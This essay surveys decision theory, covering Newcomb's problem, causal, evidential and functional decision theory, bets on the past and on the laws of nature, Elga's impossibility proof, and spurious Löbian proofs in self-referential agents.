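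Carlsmith doubts that the agents need to be perfect copies. Their choices would very plausibly remain strongly correlated even if they wore different-colored hats or there were some randomness in their surroundings. But small imperfections can restore the intervention's justification. If something private to one agent could have made her defect alone, there is a consistent world in which she defects and her copy cooperates. As in the slip model, she must then choose whether to imagine changing the private factor or the program they share.

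### The causalist's reply

Causal decision theorists deny that the intervention goes wrong in any of these cases. In their view, the agent holds the contents of the box fixed because she cannot influence them, not as a shortcut for finding a consistent history. Holding such facts fixed is the purpose of the theory, so when its results differ from those of consistent alternatives, the difference is not an approximation error.

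Carlsmith would take only one box, but he explains the appeal of taking both by imagining a friend who can see inside the opaque one. If you asked the friend which choice would leave you richer, they would always say to take both. Carlsmith finds taking both even more appealing if the predictor was your great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic before he died.

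*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) objects that an agent who follows CDT treats her action as if it were independent of all causal influence. A causalist can reply that the agent doesn't believe this. As Neal points out, a prediction can be correlated with a choice without being one of its effects. The agent may be 99% confident that the predictor foresaw her choice, whatever it turns out to be. She still follows Lewis and weighs her options using her unconditional confidence about the contents of the box, because she wants to know what each option would bring about.

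A familiar objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Schwarz, in *Poor one-boxers*, replies using a version with smaller sums. One-boxers mostly choose between $100 and $110, while two-boxers mostly choose between nothing and $10. The one-boxers end up richer because the predictor offered them better options, and each would have received $10 more by taking both boxes.

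Schwarz would like to add that a predictor could just as well have rewarded two-boxers, but admits that such a case is hard to construct. Lewis argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that a predictor cannot reverse the problem by rewarding people for choices that EDT counts as irrational. Once people are convinced that the predictor has rewarded a certain choice in advance, making that choice becomes good news, so EDT counts it as rational. A critic can therefore point out that predictors can make causalists regret their theory in a way that they cannot make followers of EDT regret theirs.

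A causalist can also agree that it would be worth becoming a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast, because she could still affect what goes into the box. Carlsmith compares this to being paid by a predictor to believe that Paris is in Ohio. Acquiring it might be rational, but the belief would still be false.

*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, defends two-boxing without relying on the claim that it is better in each possible state. Spencer and Wells present counterexamples to the general principle behind that claim, which they call causal dominance. They still recommend both boxes because they think rational choice should guide an agent towards the option with the greatest actual value. Neal, by contrast, thinks that CDT recommends one box when the predictor is almost perfect. In his view, only a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts could be that accurate,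 and according to functionalists about the mind, the simulation would be conscious. A participant then can't tell whether she is real or simulated, and if she is simulated, her choice helps to cause the prediction.

The reply shows that a causalist need not accept consistency as her standard, but it doesn't show that her own standard is correct, because the friend who says that taking both boxes would leave you richer already holds the boxes' contents fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out more generally that dominance can't settle which method of imagining alternatives to use, because every method has its own notion of one option being better in every case.

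But the causalist has a good argument against relying on consistent alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smoking problem that becomes Newcomb's problem when they rename the variables. A lesion replaces the two-boxing disposition, and cancer replaces the two-box forecast. Smoking is worth $1,000 and survival $1,000,000. Suppose the lesion fully determines whether a person smokes, and that 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of those without it get cancer. This is the same as the misreading model. To keep her alternatives consistent, a smoker has to suppose that the lesion changes with her act, so she values abstaining at $990,000 and smoking at only $11,000. She would therefore abstain to avoid cancer, even though smoking doesn't cause it.

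Leong could accept this result, since people who abstain in this story do tend to live longer. He could also question whether someone whose lesion determines her behaviour is making a decision at all. But then he would have to explain why the agent in the misreading model is making one, since her disposition determines her behaviour too.

### Changing the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) offers a way to take one box without refusing to smoke. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If a predictor or a copy computes the same function, its output changes there as well. Their formula resembles CDT's except in where the intervention takes place:

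CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(output of this decision procedure = a))

Here V is the payoff and E is its expected value. In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" makes the agent take one box and gives the opaque box a 99% chance of being full. Setting it to "both" lowers that chance to 1%. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box. In the prisoner's dilemma, setting the output sets both agents' acts, so the agent cooperates.

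Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If both work properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, and hold that it does not extend to mere correlations. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute what the smoker will decide, so her chance of having it stays the same when she imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, and she smokes.

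One could instead intervene on the agent's physical makeup, which Salamon's *Decision theory* describes as changing the agent's "innards". This also leads to one-boxing if the predictor scans those innards. But it evaluates what it would be good for the agent to be like, which can differ from what it would be good for her to do. In the slip model, setting the disposition to one-boxing yields an average of $1,000,010, more than the million in the box, because one agent in a hundred slips and takes the extra thousand too. This method also doesn't lead an agent to cooperate with a copy whose behaviour her own innards do not physically affect, whereas intervening on their shared output does.

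Leong thinks that FDT is closer to his ideal than CDT is, because changing the output everywhere removes many of the inconsistencies. But it introduces another, because if the procedure *f* returns *a* when given the input *x*, then supposing that it returns *b* is supposing something false about a mathematical function. A person might have turned left instead of right, but *f* could not have returned *b* for *x*, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been anything but 7336.

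Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the problem but regard it as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians already reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The agent needs only enough of this reasoning to work out how a prediction would differ if her procedure gave a different output. For now, though, someone has to supply FDT with a diagram of what depends on that output, and Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering such dependencies perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

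The comparison with mathematicians does not fully answer Leong. A mathematician who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true is considering something that may be true, but an agent who has worked out that *f* returns *a* knows that it doesn't return *b*, and still has to say what would follow if it did.

Leong proposes replacing *f* with a different procedure, *f*′, that actually returns *b*. The agent then imagines a world in which she runs *f*′ and every process linked to her decision responds to *f*′. Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected a similar idea. They argue that the actual predictor forecasts the output of *f*, so to keep the forecast accurate, the agent has to imagine that the predictor acts as if *f* behaved like *f*′. That brings back the impossible supposition they were trying to avoid.

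This objection isn't decisive when the predictor examines the agent before filling the box. In Leong's alternative, the agent ran *f*′ all along, and the predictor examined that agent and correctly forecast what *f*′ returns. This requires no false assumptions about *f*. The same approach works for two agents copied from a single original, because if the original had been different, both copies would have been different too.

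Leong's approach works less well if the agents match by coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens and humans who independently arrive at the same arithmetic and the same decision theory. If a human had run *f*′, the aliens' history would have been the same, and they would still be running *f*. A world where only the human changes is consistent, but the human and the aliens no longer match. To keep them matched, Leong has to substitute *f*′ on both sides, which requires knowing which processes are linked to which decisions. He takes this notion from FDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for identifying the links.

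## What if the payoff depends on the very difference that was ignored?

In Newcomb's problem, the part of the past that has to change is easy to see because it includes a forecast and the contents of a box. If Dorr is right, most decisions require only a microscopic change, which the driver can ignore because her journey time does not depend on it. But an agent cannot ignore even a microscopic difference if her payoff depends on it. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, published two such cases in 2013 and 2014.

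### A bet on the past

An agent takes Bet 1 by raising her arm and Bet 2 by keeping it down. Both bets concern a proposition P: that the state of the universe yesterday at noon, together with the actual laws of nature, necessitates that she keep her arm down. In Ahmed's version she is highly confident that determinism is true. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, makes her certain of it, which simplifies the arithmetic, and gives these payoffs in dollars:

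| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise her arm) | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 (keep it down) | 1 | −10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false. She has no influence over yesterday's state or the laws, so if she holds P fixed, as CDT seems to require, she should take Bet 1. With *p* as her probability for P, the values are

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

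But if determinism is true, P is true exactly when she keeps her arm down, so everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1, and nobody wins or loses $10. Ahmed concludes that only Bet 2 is rational, and Kment agrees, because taking Bet 1 is much like betting that you are not taking that bet.

McNamara makes the same point with a simpler example. You win $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept the bet, and lose $1 if they do not. Accepting seems to guarantee that you win $1. But if you seldom gamble and think there is a 20% chance that you will accept, holding the past and the laws fixed gives accepting an expected value of $0.20 − $0.80 = −$0.60, so you would decline.

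In these cases, the payoff must depend on P itself. If a bookmaker instead inferred whether P is true from the position of the agent's arm and paid her accordingly, raising her arm would cause her to lose $1, and under CDT she should keep it down. An ordinary bookmaker could hardly settle the bet any other way, since nobody can find out whether P is true by examining yesterday's particles. So the agent has to care about P directly, or deal with someone who knows whether it is true without looking at her arm. This makes the case strange, though perhaps no stranger than Newcomb's problem.

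### A difference of one digit

In the baker's map, the relevant difference can be as small as one digit. Let the digit that represented the driver's decision now be 1 if the agent will keep her arm down and 0 if she will raise it. P then amounts to the claim that this digit was 1 at the start. As before, changing the digit gives a consistent history in which she makes the other choice, and the two histories look the same until shortly before the decision. But the bet depends on the digit that was changed.

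The decision's background term now enters the equation for the payoff, so the first condition of the earlier proof fails. Suppose an agent takes Bet 2 and wins $1. If she switches to Bet 1 while P stays true, she gains $9. But the background change that would have made her switch also makes P false, which costs her $11. The true change is therefore $9 − $11 = −$2, and the intervention leaves out the $11 loss.

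When she thinks P has a 50% chance of being true, CDT values Bet 1 at 4.5 and Bet 2 at −4.5, but in consistent alternatives they are worth −1 and 1. CDT therefore overvalues Bet 1 by 5.5 and undervalues Bet 2 by the same amount. The bets' values in consistent alternatives differ by only 2, so these errors are far too large to meet the half-gap condition.

Leong can accept this result as another case where the approximation fails. On his view, the agent should use the consistent alternative and so choose Bet 2. But before relying on the intervention, an agent then has to check both that the alternative past would look the same as the real one and that she does not care about any of the differences between them.

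We can't exclude such differences on the grounds that nobody can have them in mind, because P identifies a feature of yesterday's state by what that state and the laws entail, just as Dorr's scholar Lavinia did for the early universe. Anyone who can think about a fact can also care about it or bet on it.

### A bet on the laws

In Ahmed's other case, as Williamson and Sandgren tell it, a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a certain deterministic system of laws, *L*, governs the universe. Her evidence strongly favours *L*. She must endorse or deny *L* in her conclusion, and she cares only about being right. Being right is worth 1 to her and being wrong is worth 0. She should obviously endorse *L*.

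Lewis's small miracle leads to the opposite advice. If *L* is true, then had she chosen differently, a miracle would have occurred and *L* would have been false. So if she endorses *L*, denying it would have been correct, and if she denies it, endorsing it would have been wrong. This assumes, for simplicity, that if *L* is in fact false, it would have been false whatever she wrote.

| What is actually the case | Value of endorsing L | Value of denying L |
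|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will endorse it | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she will deny it | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0 | 1 |

Denying *L* is never worse, and is better if *L* is false. If she is 90% confident of *L* and thinks she is equally likely to endorse or deny it whether or not it is true, endorsing has a value of 0.45 and denying 0.55. Frank's problem with the glass of water had the same source, because a different act would have made his law false too.

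Consistent alternatives avoid this because *L*, if true, remains true in all of them. Endorsing is then worth 0.9 and denying 0.1. An intervention on the scientist's answer gives the same values if the model has a variable for *L* that does not depend on what she writes. So the bet on the laws is a problem for Lewis's account of what the intervention represents, whereas the bet on the past is a problem for the intervention itself.

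### Bets that go wrong for consistent alternatives

So far Leong's view seems to do better than its rivals, but two further bets are problems for it. One of them, Kment's, reverses the roles of the past and the laws. In the bet on the past, P is the proposition that yesterday's state, whatever it might have been, leads to a lowered arm under the laws *as they actually are*. In Kment's bet, P₂ is the proposition that yesterday's state *as it actually was* leads to a lowered arm under the laws, whatever they might have been. The payoffs are the same as before, and P₂ is true in our world exactly when P is.

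But P and P₂ can have different truth values in other worlds. If someone keeps her arm down, then in the nearest lawful world where she raises it, yesterday's state is slightly different and P is false. P₂ remains true there, because it is about the state of *our* world, and that state still leads to a lowered arm under the same laws. If her payoff for Bet 1 is what she would receive in that world, it is $10, and Bet 1 is again better by $9 in every case, even though everyone who takes it loses $1.

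In Williamson and Sandgren's bet on history, a scientist who is certain of determinism has strong evidence that the universe was once in a particular state, and she must endorse or deny that it was. On Dorr's theory, the state would have been different had she answered differently. The table for the bet on the laws therefore applies, with the claim about the state in place of *L*, and she again does at least as well by denying what she believes. A follower of Dorr might reply that nobody faces such a bet. Williamson and Sandgren answer that causal decision theorists already want their theory to handle far-fetched cases such as Newcomb's problem, and that making correct linguistic judgments does little to make up for losing money.

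Leong can reply to both bets because the agent can consider every world that fits what she knows, treating each as a hypothesis about which world is ours. He does not have to start from the actual world and look for its nearest lawful neighbour. If our world is one where she raises her arm, then that world's state yesterday led to a raised arm, P₂ is false, and Bet 1 loses. The history bet also comes out right if she has no idea which answer the supposed state leads to, since endorsing the claim is then no evidence against it.

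A drawback of this reply is that Leong must weight consistent worlds by their probability given each act, as EDT does. In the smoking lesion problem, these weights favoured abstaining, whereas CDT's weights on the same worlds favoured smoking. The betting cases therefore give Leong a reason to adopt EDT's weights as well as consistent worlds.

### Elga's proof

A causal decision theorist might look for a better way of imagining other choices that lets her bet sensibly on the laws and still two-box. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very wide class allows both. Theories in this class value an option by averaging over the ways things might be on the supposition that the agent takes it. Each supposition need only yield ordinary probabilities and make it certain that she takes the option. The class includes EDT and the versions of CDT due to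 Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Skyrms.

Let D say that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose the agent thinks D is more likely true than false. Let H say that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she will raise her hand now. H is about 1900 only, and it can be true even if D is false. Elga considers two decisions with the same options and the same starting probabilities:

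- Betting on the laws: raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0.
- Newcomb on the past: she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and a further $1,000 if she keeps her hand down.

The second decision has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of a full box. She cannot influence what happened in 1900, and keeping her hand down leaves her $1,000 better off whether H is true or false. The argument for taking both boxes therefore supports keeping her hand down.

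If she raises her hand and D is true, H must also be true. If she keeps it down and D is true, H must be false. The proof uses only these facts:

1. On the supposition that she raises her hand, let *a* be the probability that D and H are both true, and *b* the probability that H is true and D false. Endorsing D has a value of *a*.
2. On the supposition that she keeps it down, let *d* be the probability that H is true and D false, and *f* the probability that both are false. Denying D has a value of *d* + *f*.
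3. To bet sensibly on the laws, she needs *a* > *d* + *f*, so *a* must be greater than *d*.
4. In the Newcomb case, the probability of the million is *a* + *b* if she raises her hand and *d* if she keeps it down. She should keep it down however small the extra prize is compared with the million, so *d* must be at least *a* + *b*, and therefore at least *a*.
5. But *a* cannot be greater than *d* if *d* is at least as great as *a*.

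We can see the conflict by holding one thing fixed at a time. Suppose she assigns probability 0.9 to D and 0.5 to H.

| What stays fixed | If she raises her hand | If she keeps it down |
|---|---|---|
| The past (H stays at 0.5) | D has a probability of at most 0.5 | D has a probability of at most 0.5 |
| The laws (D stays at 0.9) | H has a probability of at least 0.9 | H has a probability of at most 0.1 |

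If the past stays fixed, she follows the argument for two boxes but no longer has any reason to endorse a law she was 90% sure of. If the laws stay fixed, she endorses D but gives up two-boxing in the Newcomb case, because raising her hand makes the million much more probable. She cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed at these values. If *h* is her fixed probability for H, then the probability of D is at most *h* when she raises her hand and at most 1 − *h* when she keeps it down. Either *h* or 1 − *h* is at most one half, but she thinks D is more likely than that.

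Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, discusses ways to reject each of the three commitments and does not choose between them. Someone could refuse to bet on D, for example by holding that our choices influence the laws, or could abandon the method of supposition. Someone could also follow Dorr and Loewer in holding the laws fixed, letting the past vary, and giving up two-boxing in the Newcomb case. Elga suggests that defenders of this last option could excuse the odd result because the agent's values are so eccentric.

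Leong's view fits this last option. It holds the laws fixed and already favours taking one box when a different choice requires a different forecast, so the proof is not much of a problem for him. It is a bigger problem for a causal decision theorist who wanted his view to justify all of her interventions, because even a new account of the worlds she imagines would not give her both results.

### Does deliberation change the probabilities?

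Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. Elga gives the agent the same probabilities in both decisions. According to Fusco, the prizes can change how likely the agent thinks she is to do each act, and therefore what she believes about a prediction of her act. By the time she acts, her probabilities may differ between the two decisions.

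Fusco illustrates this with two problems about someone who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can take a free bus to Secaucus. In the first, a reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected him to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected him to go. In the second, a predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she expected him to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. He begins 75% confident that he will stay, and has the same confidence that each predictor expects him to stay.

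| | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | 7.50 | 3.75 |
| Second problem | 15 | 20 |

In the first problem, CDT favours staying. As the agent leans towards staying, he grows more confident that the $10 is in Hoboken, which makes staying look even better. In the second, going is better by $5 whatever he believes, and as he leans towards going, he loses confidence that he has the $20. His choices differ although he began both problems with the same probabilities. No single set of *final* probabilities would support both choices, and Fusco argues that Elga's proof establishes only a result of this kind.

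If he faces both problems at once, the prizes add up. Staying pays $30 if the predictors expected it and nothing otherwise, while going pays $25 or $20. Going is no longer better in every state, so a commitment to two-boxing does not determine his choice. Fusco treats a combination of Elga's two decisions the same way.

Fusco shows that the shared starting point can't be taken for granted, but her reply does not seem to be enough. Suppose that while considering the bet on the laws, the agent becomes almost certain that she will raise her hand, and so thinks D and H are very likely both true. To confirm that raising it is better, she has to suppose that she keeps it down. If H stays fixed, D must then be false wherever H is true, and denying D would have been right. In general, if *h* is her probability for H, endorsing D is worth at most *h* and denying it is worth at least *h*. This holds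 for every value of *h*, so deliberation can't make endorsing D the better option. The agent has to let H vary in the bet on the laws and hold it fixed in the Newcomb case.

Fusco says that an account of deliberation need not settle whether the past or the laws would have been different. That seems right for the New Jersey problems, where the predictor can be wrong, but it is less convincing for Elga's, where H and D together rule out one of the acts.

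### Keeping the past and the laws

Several repairs try to hold both the past and the laws fixed. Williamson and Sandgren propose doing so with impossible worlds, which Daniel Nolan had already used to analyse counterfactuals. In the closest world where the scientist denies *L*, the past and the laws are the same as in the actual world, although together they entail that she endorses *L*. If *L* is true, it is also true in that world, so her denial is wrong there. Endorsing *L* therefore has the better payoff exactly when *L* is true.

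Williamson and Sandgren require the impossibility to be local, so that not everything is true in such a world. Each contradiction or broken law beyond the one needed to make the act happen makes a world less close to ours. They compare a world in which every proposition is true with one in which Thomas Hobbes squared the circle but kept it secret, and count the second as much more like ours. The drawback is that we may not infer everything that follows from what would have been true, because what would have been true includes the contradiction. We also have to say how good it is for an agent to be in an impossible world. Schwarz had suggested a similar approach in a 2014 blog post on decisions under determinism, as Williamson and Sandgren note, but he was uneasy about assigning values to contradictory outcomes.

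This repair is incompatible with Leong's view that only consistent worlds matter. Under this repair, the agent should consider a world with her actual past, her actual laws and a different act, whereas Leong thought that considering such a world needed a justification.

Their alternative proposal uses only possible worlds and changes what the bet is about. When a scientist endorses *L*, she plausibly means that *this* world obeys it. "This world" is then a rigid designator, an expression that picks out the same thing in every imagined situation. If she had written something else, a miracle might have occurred, but it would still have been true that this world, the one where she in fact wrote her paper, obeys *L*. On this reading, endorsing *L* pays exactly when *L* is true, even if Lewis is right about miracles.

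Someone might insist on a bet about the laws of whatever world would have resulted. Williamson and Sandgren reply that the hypotheses in a genuine decision must hold whatever the agent does, and that this bet violates that requirement. CDT would then give no advice about it. Leong could accept the rigid reading, since it requires no inconsistent world. But he doesn't need it for the bet on the laws, and Kment's second bet is a counterexample to the nearest-lawful-worlds approach precisely because it refers rigidly to the actual past.

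Rigid reference also makes it easy to construct self-defeating bets. Williamson and Sandgren describe one that costs $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. Declining it is worth nothing. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that you will take it. If you hold fixed whether you actually take it, taking it has a value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = $78, even though nobody can win the $100.

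Gallow's semantics also lets the laws stay fixed for one question and the past for another. In Ahmed's cases, it seems to give the right advice about the laws, because a model of the scientist's answer and *L* keeps *L* fixed when her answer changes. But it seems to give the wrong advice about the past, because a model of the agent's bet and *P* also keeps *P* fixed, so it recommends Bet 1. Gallow can escape Elga's proof because the theory doesn't require one set of probabilities over complete worlds. For the same reason, it doesn't supply the complete, consistent alternative that Leong wants.

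### Leaving out what cannot happen

Both of Williamson and Sandgren's methods make P a fixed fact in the bet on the past, and so lead to Bet 1. They deal with this separately. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, generalise Lewis's version of CDT by adding a step before the calculation. The agent first removes every combination of an act and a state that she knows would break the actual laws. For each act, she then rescales her probabilities for the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and calculates the value as usual:

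U(a) = Σₛ P(s | *a* and *s* do not conflict with the laws) · u(a, s)

In the bet on the past, the agent removes Bet 1 from the column where P is true and Bet 2 from the column where P is false, which leaves Bet 1 worth −1 and Bet 2 worth 1. In ordinary decisions, including Newcomb's problem in its usual form, she doesn't know which combinations of act and state to remove, so she removes none and follows CDT.

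The philosopher James Joyce responds differently. He argues that the bet on the past is not a genuine decision. Each state allows only one act, so in his view the agent is finding out what she will do, not choosing it. Sandgren and Williamson object with a case in which each state rules out only one of three acts. A dash marks a combination of state and act that the laws exclude, and the number in brackets is what the payoff would otherwise have been.

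| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | – (100) | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | – (0) | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | – (0) |

Every state leaves two acts open, so Joyce should count this as a decision. If the agent thinks the states equally likely, ordinary CDT values A at about 33 and B and C at about 7 each, but she can't get the 100. Once she removes the excluded combinations, A is worth 0, and B and C are worth 10 each.

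Sandgren and Williamson leave open how certain she must be before she removes a combination. If they require complete certainty, a small loss of confidence can reverse the advice. Suppose she is only 99% sure that P goes with a lowered arm and not-P with a raised one. She then removes nothing, and Bet 1 is again better by $9, although someone who takes it should expect to lose about $0.89. If they require only high confidence, they have to defend a threshold, and any particular number looks arbitrary.

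Their theory is largely compatible with Leong's. It disregards payoffs that occur in no lawful world, and gives the agent a test for when to distrust an intervention. But it does not replace the disregarded payoffs with ones from a consistent alternative, and in an ordinary Newcomb problem it still recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, while Leong would take one.

### Assuming that the option is possible

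Under Kment's more sweeping change, an agent should never consider a world that differs from ours in any fact her decision does not causally affect, and should evaluate each option *on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts*. To evaluate Bet 1, she assumes that the past and the laws allow her to raise her arm, so P is false and she loses $1. For Bet 2, she assumes the opposite and wins $1. Kment's own bet, with P₂, comes out the same way.

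You hold so much fixed because it makes sense to defer to a better-informed version of yourself. Someone who shared your values and knew all the facts that your decision doesn't affect would evaluate your options in light of those facts, so you should use your best estimate of that person's evaluation. But if those facts rule an option out, the better-informed person can't assign it a value without supposing that some known fact is false. You therefore restrict your estimate to the cases where the option has a value.

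Kment proves that the result is a mixture of the two familiar theories. Let *x* be the agent's probability that unaffected facts settle whether she takes option *a*, given that *a* is compatible with them. Then

value of *a* = x · (EDT's value if they settle it) + (1 − x) · (CDT's value if they do not)

Someone certain that her choice is undetermined follows CDT, and someone certain that it is determined follows EDT. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time about choices that earlier facts settle, and *x* is the same for both options, the sums are the same as for the mixture of consistent alternatives in the slip model. One-boxing is then better if *x* is greater than about 1/980, so an agent who gives determinism even a small chance should take one box. Under the same formula, a smoker who is certain of determinism should abstain in the lesion example, as she should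 under EDT.

Kment's theory can also recommend betting against a law that the agent thinks is probably true. In his example, she divides her confidence among three hypotheses:

- 60%: *L* is true and determines that she will deny it.
- 10%: *L* is true and determines that she will endorse it.
- 30%: *L* is false, and the laws leave both answers open.

Her probability for *L* is 70%. But the first hypothesis rules out endorsing *L*, so she sets that hypothesis aside when she evaluates endorsing, which is then worth 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. When she evaluates denying *L*, she sets aside the second hypothesis, and denying is worth 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. She should therefore deny *L*. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because a bet on *L* can win only if *L* allows her to make it.

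This theory fits Leong's first premise well, because every world in the calculation is possible and obeys its own laws, and the agent treats it as a way our world might be. But the theory does not support his claim that interventions approximate such worlds in ordinary decisions. Leong allows a smoker to imagine a different private cause of her choice while the lesion stays the same. If determinism is true, Kment counts that private cause as another unaffected fact and holds it fixed along with the lesion. A consistent alternative with a different past then matters only as a hypothesis about the actual past.

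### Letting the context decide

Elga suggests instead holding the laws fixed in one decision and the past in another. McNamara develops a theory of this kind, starting from the observation that the same counterfactual can be true in one conversation and false in another. Suppose a man who is not suicidal stands on the edge of a roof and then steps back. One observer says that he would have died if he had jumped, because there was no net below. Another says that he would have lived, because he would have jumped only if there had been a net. Both seem right, because the first observer holds the scene fixed and the second lets it vary with the man's reasons.

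McNamara thinks that Ahmed's cases rely on this variability and do not discredit the idea that an agent should choose by the expected causal consequences of her acts. The contextual theory is meant to keep that idea, give the right advice about both bets, and allow someone who is certain of determinism to regard herself as free.

Leong could adopt part of this approach. The agent could use lawful worlds in which the past differs, and P with it, when the payoff depends on P, but ignore that difference and intervene when the payoff depends only on roads and traffic. However, Leong could not follow a contextual theory that tells her to hold the past fixed and suppose that the laws fail in Elga's Newcomb case, because every alternative he counts as consistent obeys the actual laws.

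Elga adds that a contextual theory has to specify how a decision determines what to hold fixed, which is hardest when one decision combines both of his cases. Suppose that raising a hand endorses D for a large prize, keeping it down earns $1,000, and the agent also receives $1 million if H is true. She makes only one choice, so if she holds the laws fixed for one prize and the past fixed for another, she needs a rule for combining the results. If she holds the laws fixed throughout, as Leong would, raising her hand makes both the large prize and the million more probable.

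## What if the agent already knows it will not take the other option?

Leong could handle the bets on the past by letting the agent consider every world that fits what she knows. That reply needs at least one such world for each option, but some options may have none, because a world can obey every law of nature and still contradict what the agent knows. If the driver somehow knows that she will turn right this morning, she doesn't turn left in any world that fits her knowledge, even if a left turn would break none of those laws.

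EDT has the same difficulty, because P(s | a) is zero divided by zero when the agent is certain not to take option a. CDT avoids this because P(s | do(a)) has a value even when the act has probability zero. But Leong justifies that value by appealing to a consistent counterfactual world, so he has to say which world he means when the agent's knowledge rules out every such world.

### A box that shows its contents

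In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and the small one holds $1,000. A predictor that never makes mistakes has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it forecast that the agent, on seeing the million, would take only the large box. She sees the million, so she can infer that she will take only the large box. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong says that it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what she should do, because the description allows only one choice.

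What an agent receives depends on how she would respond to a full box and to an empty one.

| Response to a full box | Response to an empty box | What she sees | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |

There is no row in which she sees the million and takes both boxes. CDT recommends taking both boxes because it assigns that combination a payoff of $1,001,000.

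The last two rows are puzzling because they describe how an agent would respond to something she can never see. Leong dealt with this in an earlier post, *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A motorist finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and takes him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $50 when they arrive. If she predicts perfectly, a hitchhiker who never pays is never in town, so we cannot ask what he does there. But both we and the motorist can ask what his decision procedure returns when given an input that represents being in town.

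### Five dollars or ten

The second case needs no predictor. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it knows that it always takes the better option, it can infer that it won't take the $5.

This can cause problems. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that goes wrong by reasoning about its own code. The program has access to its own code and that of its surroundings, which pay out whatever it takes. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, the search succeeds if given enough time, so the program takes the $5.

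Let P be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this too, by applying steps 1 to 3 to its own code.
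5. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.
6. So P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof is valid. Its second half is true in the logician's sense of "if", but it wrongly describes what would happen if the program took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such proofs spurious. More reasoning does not correct the mistake, because the program makes the sentence it proved true by acting on it.

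How easily this happens depends on the search. A program that looks for any proofs about the two options, shortest first, will take the $10 here, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove. But if its surroundings compute the same payoffs in a more complicated way, the shortest proof may be spurious. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), which concerns updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, traces the danger for such programs to self-knowledge. The argument requires the program to know that it would find a proof that the $10 pays nothing before any proof that it pays something else. A malicious helper can also cause the error. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) constructs a program that checks a proof it receives from outside and fails because the proof is valid but spurious.

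An intervention avoids the problem. If we set the choice to $10 and delete whatever computed it, the agent gets $10. But someone must first separate the choice from the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we have already done most of that separating when we describe a problem from outside and consider placing different agents in it. An agent inside the problem can't simply observe how the outcome depends on its choice.

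### Erasing information

Leong proposes that we forget, or pretend to forget, some of what we know about the agent until we have several consistent alternatives, and then compare them.

With the two bills, taking the $5 conflicts with the knowledge that the agent maximises its money. We erase that knowledge and keep only the fact that the agent takes the $5 with some probability *p*. The amount it can expect is

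5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

which is highest when *p* is 0, so it should take the $10. Leong sees no cost in the erasure, since the agent has no need to know whether it is a maximiser.

When we erase which choice the agent makes in the transparent-box problem, we must also erase the information that the agent sees the million, because it reveals the choice. Leong also widens the question from the agent who sees the million to whichever agent reaches the end of the problem. Agents who take one box receive $1,000,000 and those who take both receive $1,000, so he endorses taking one box.

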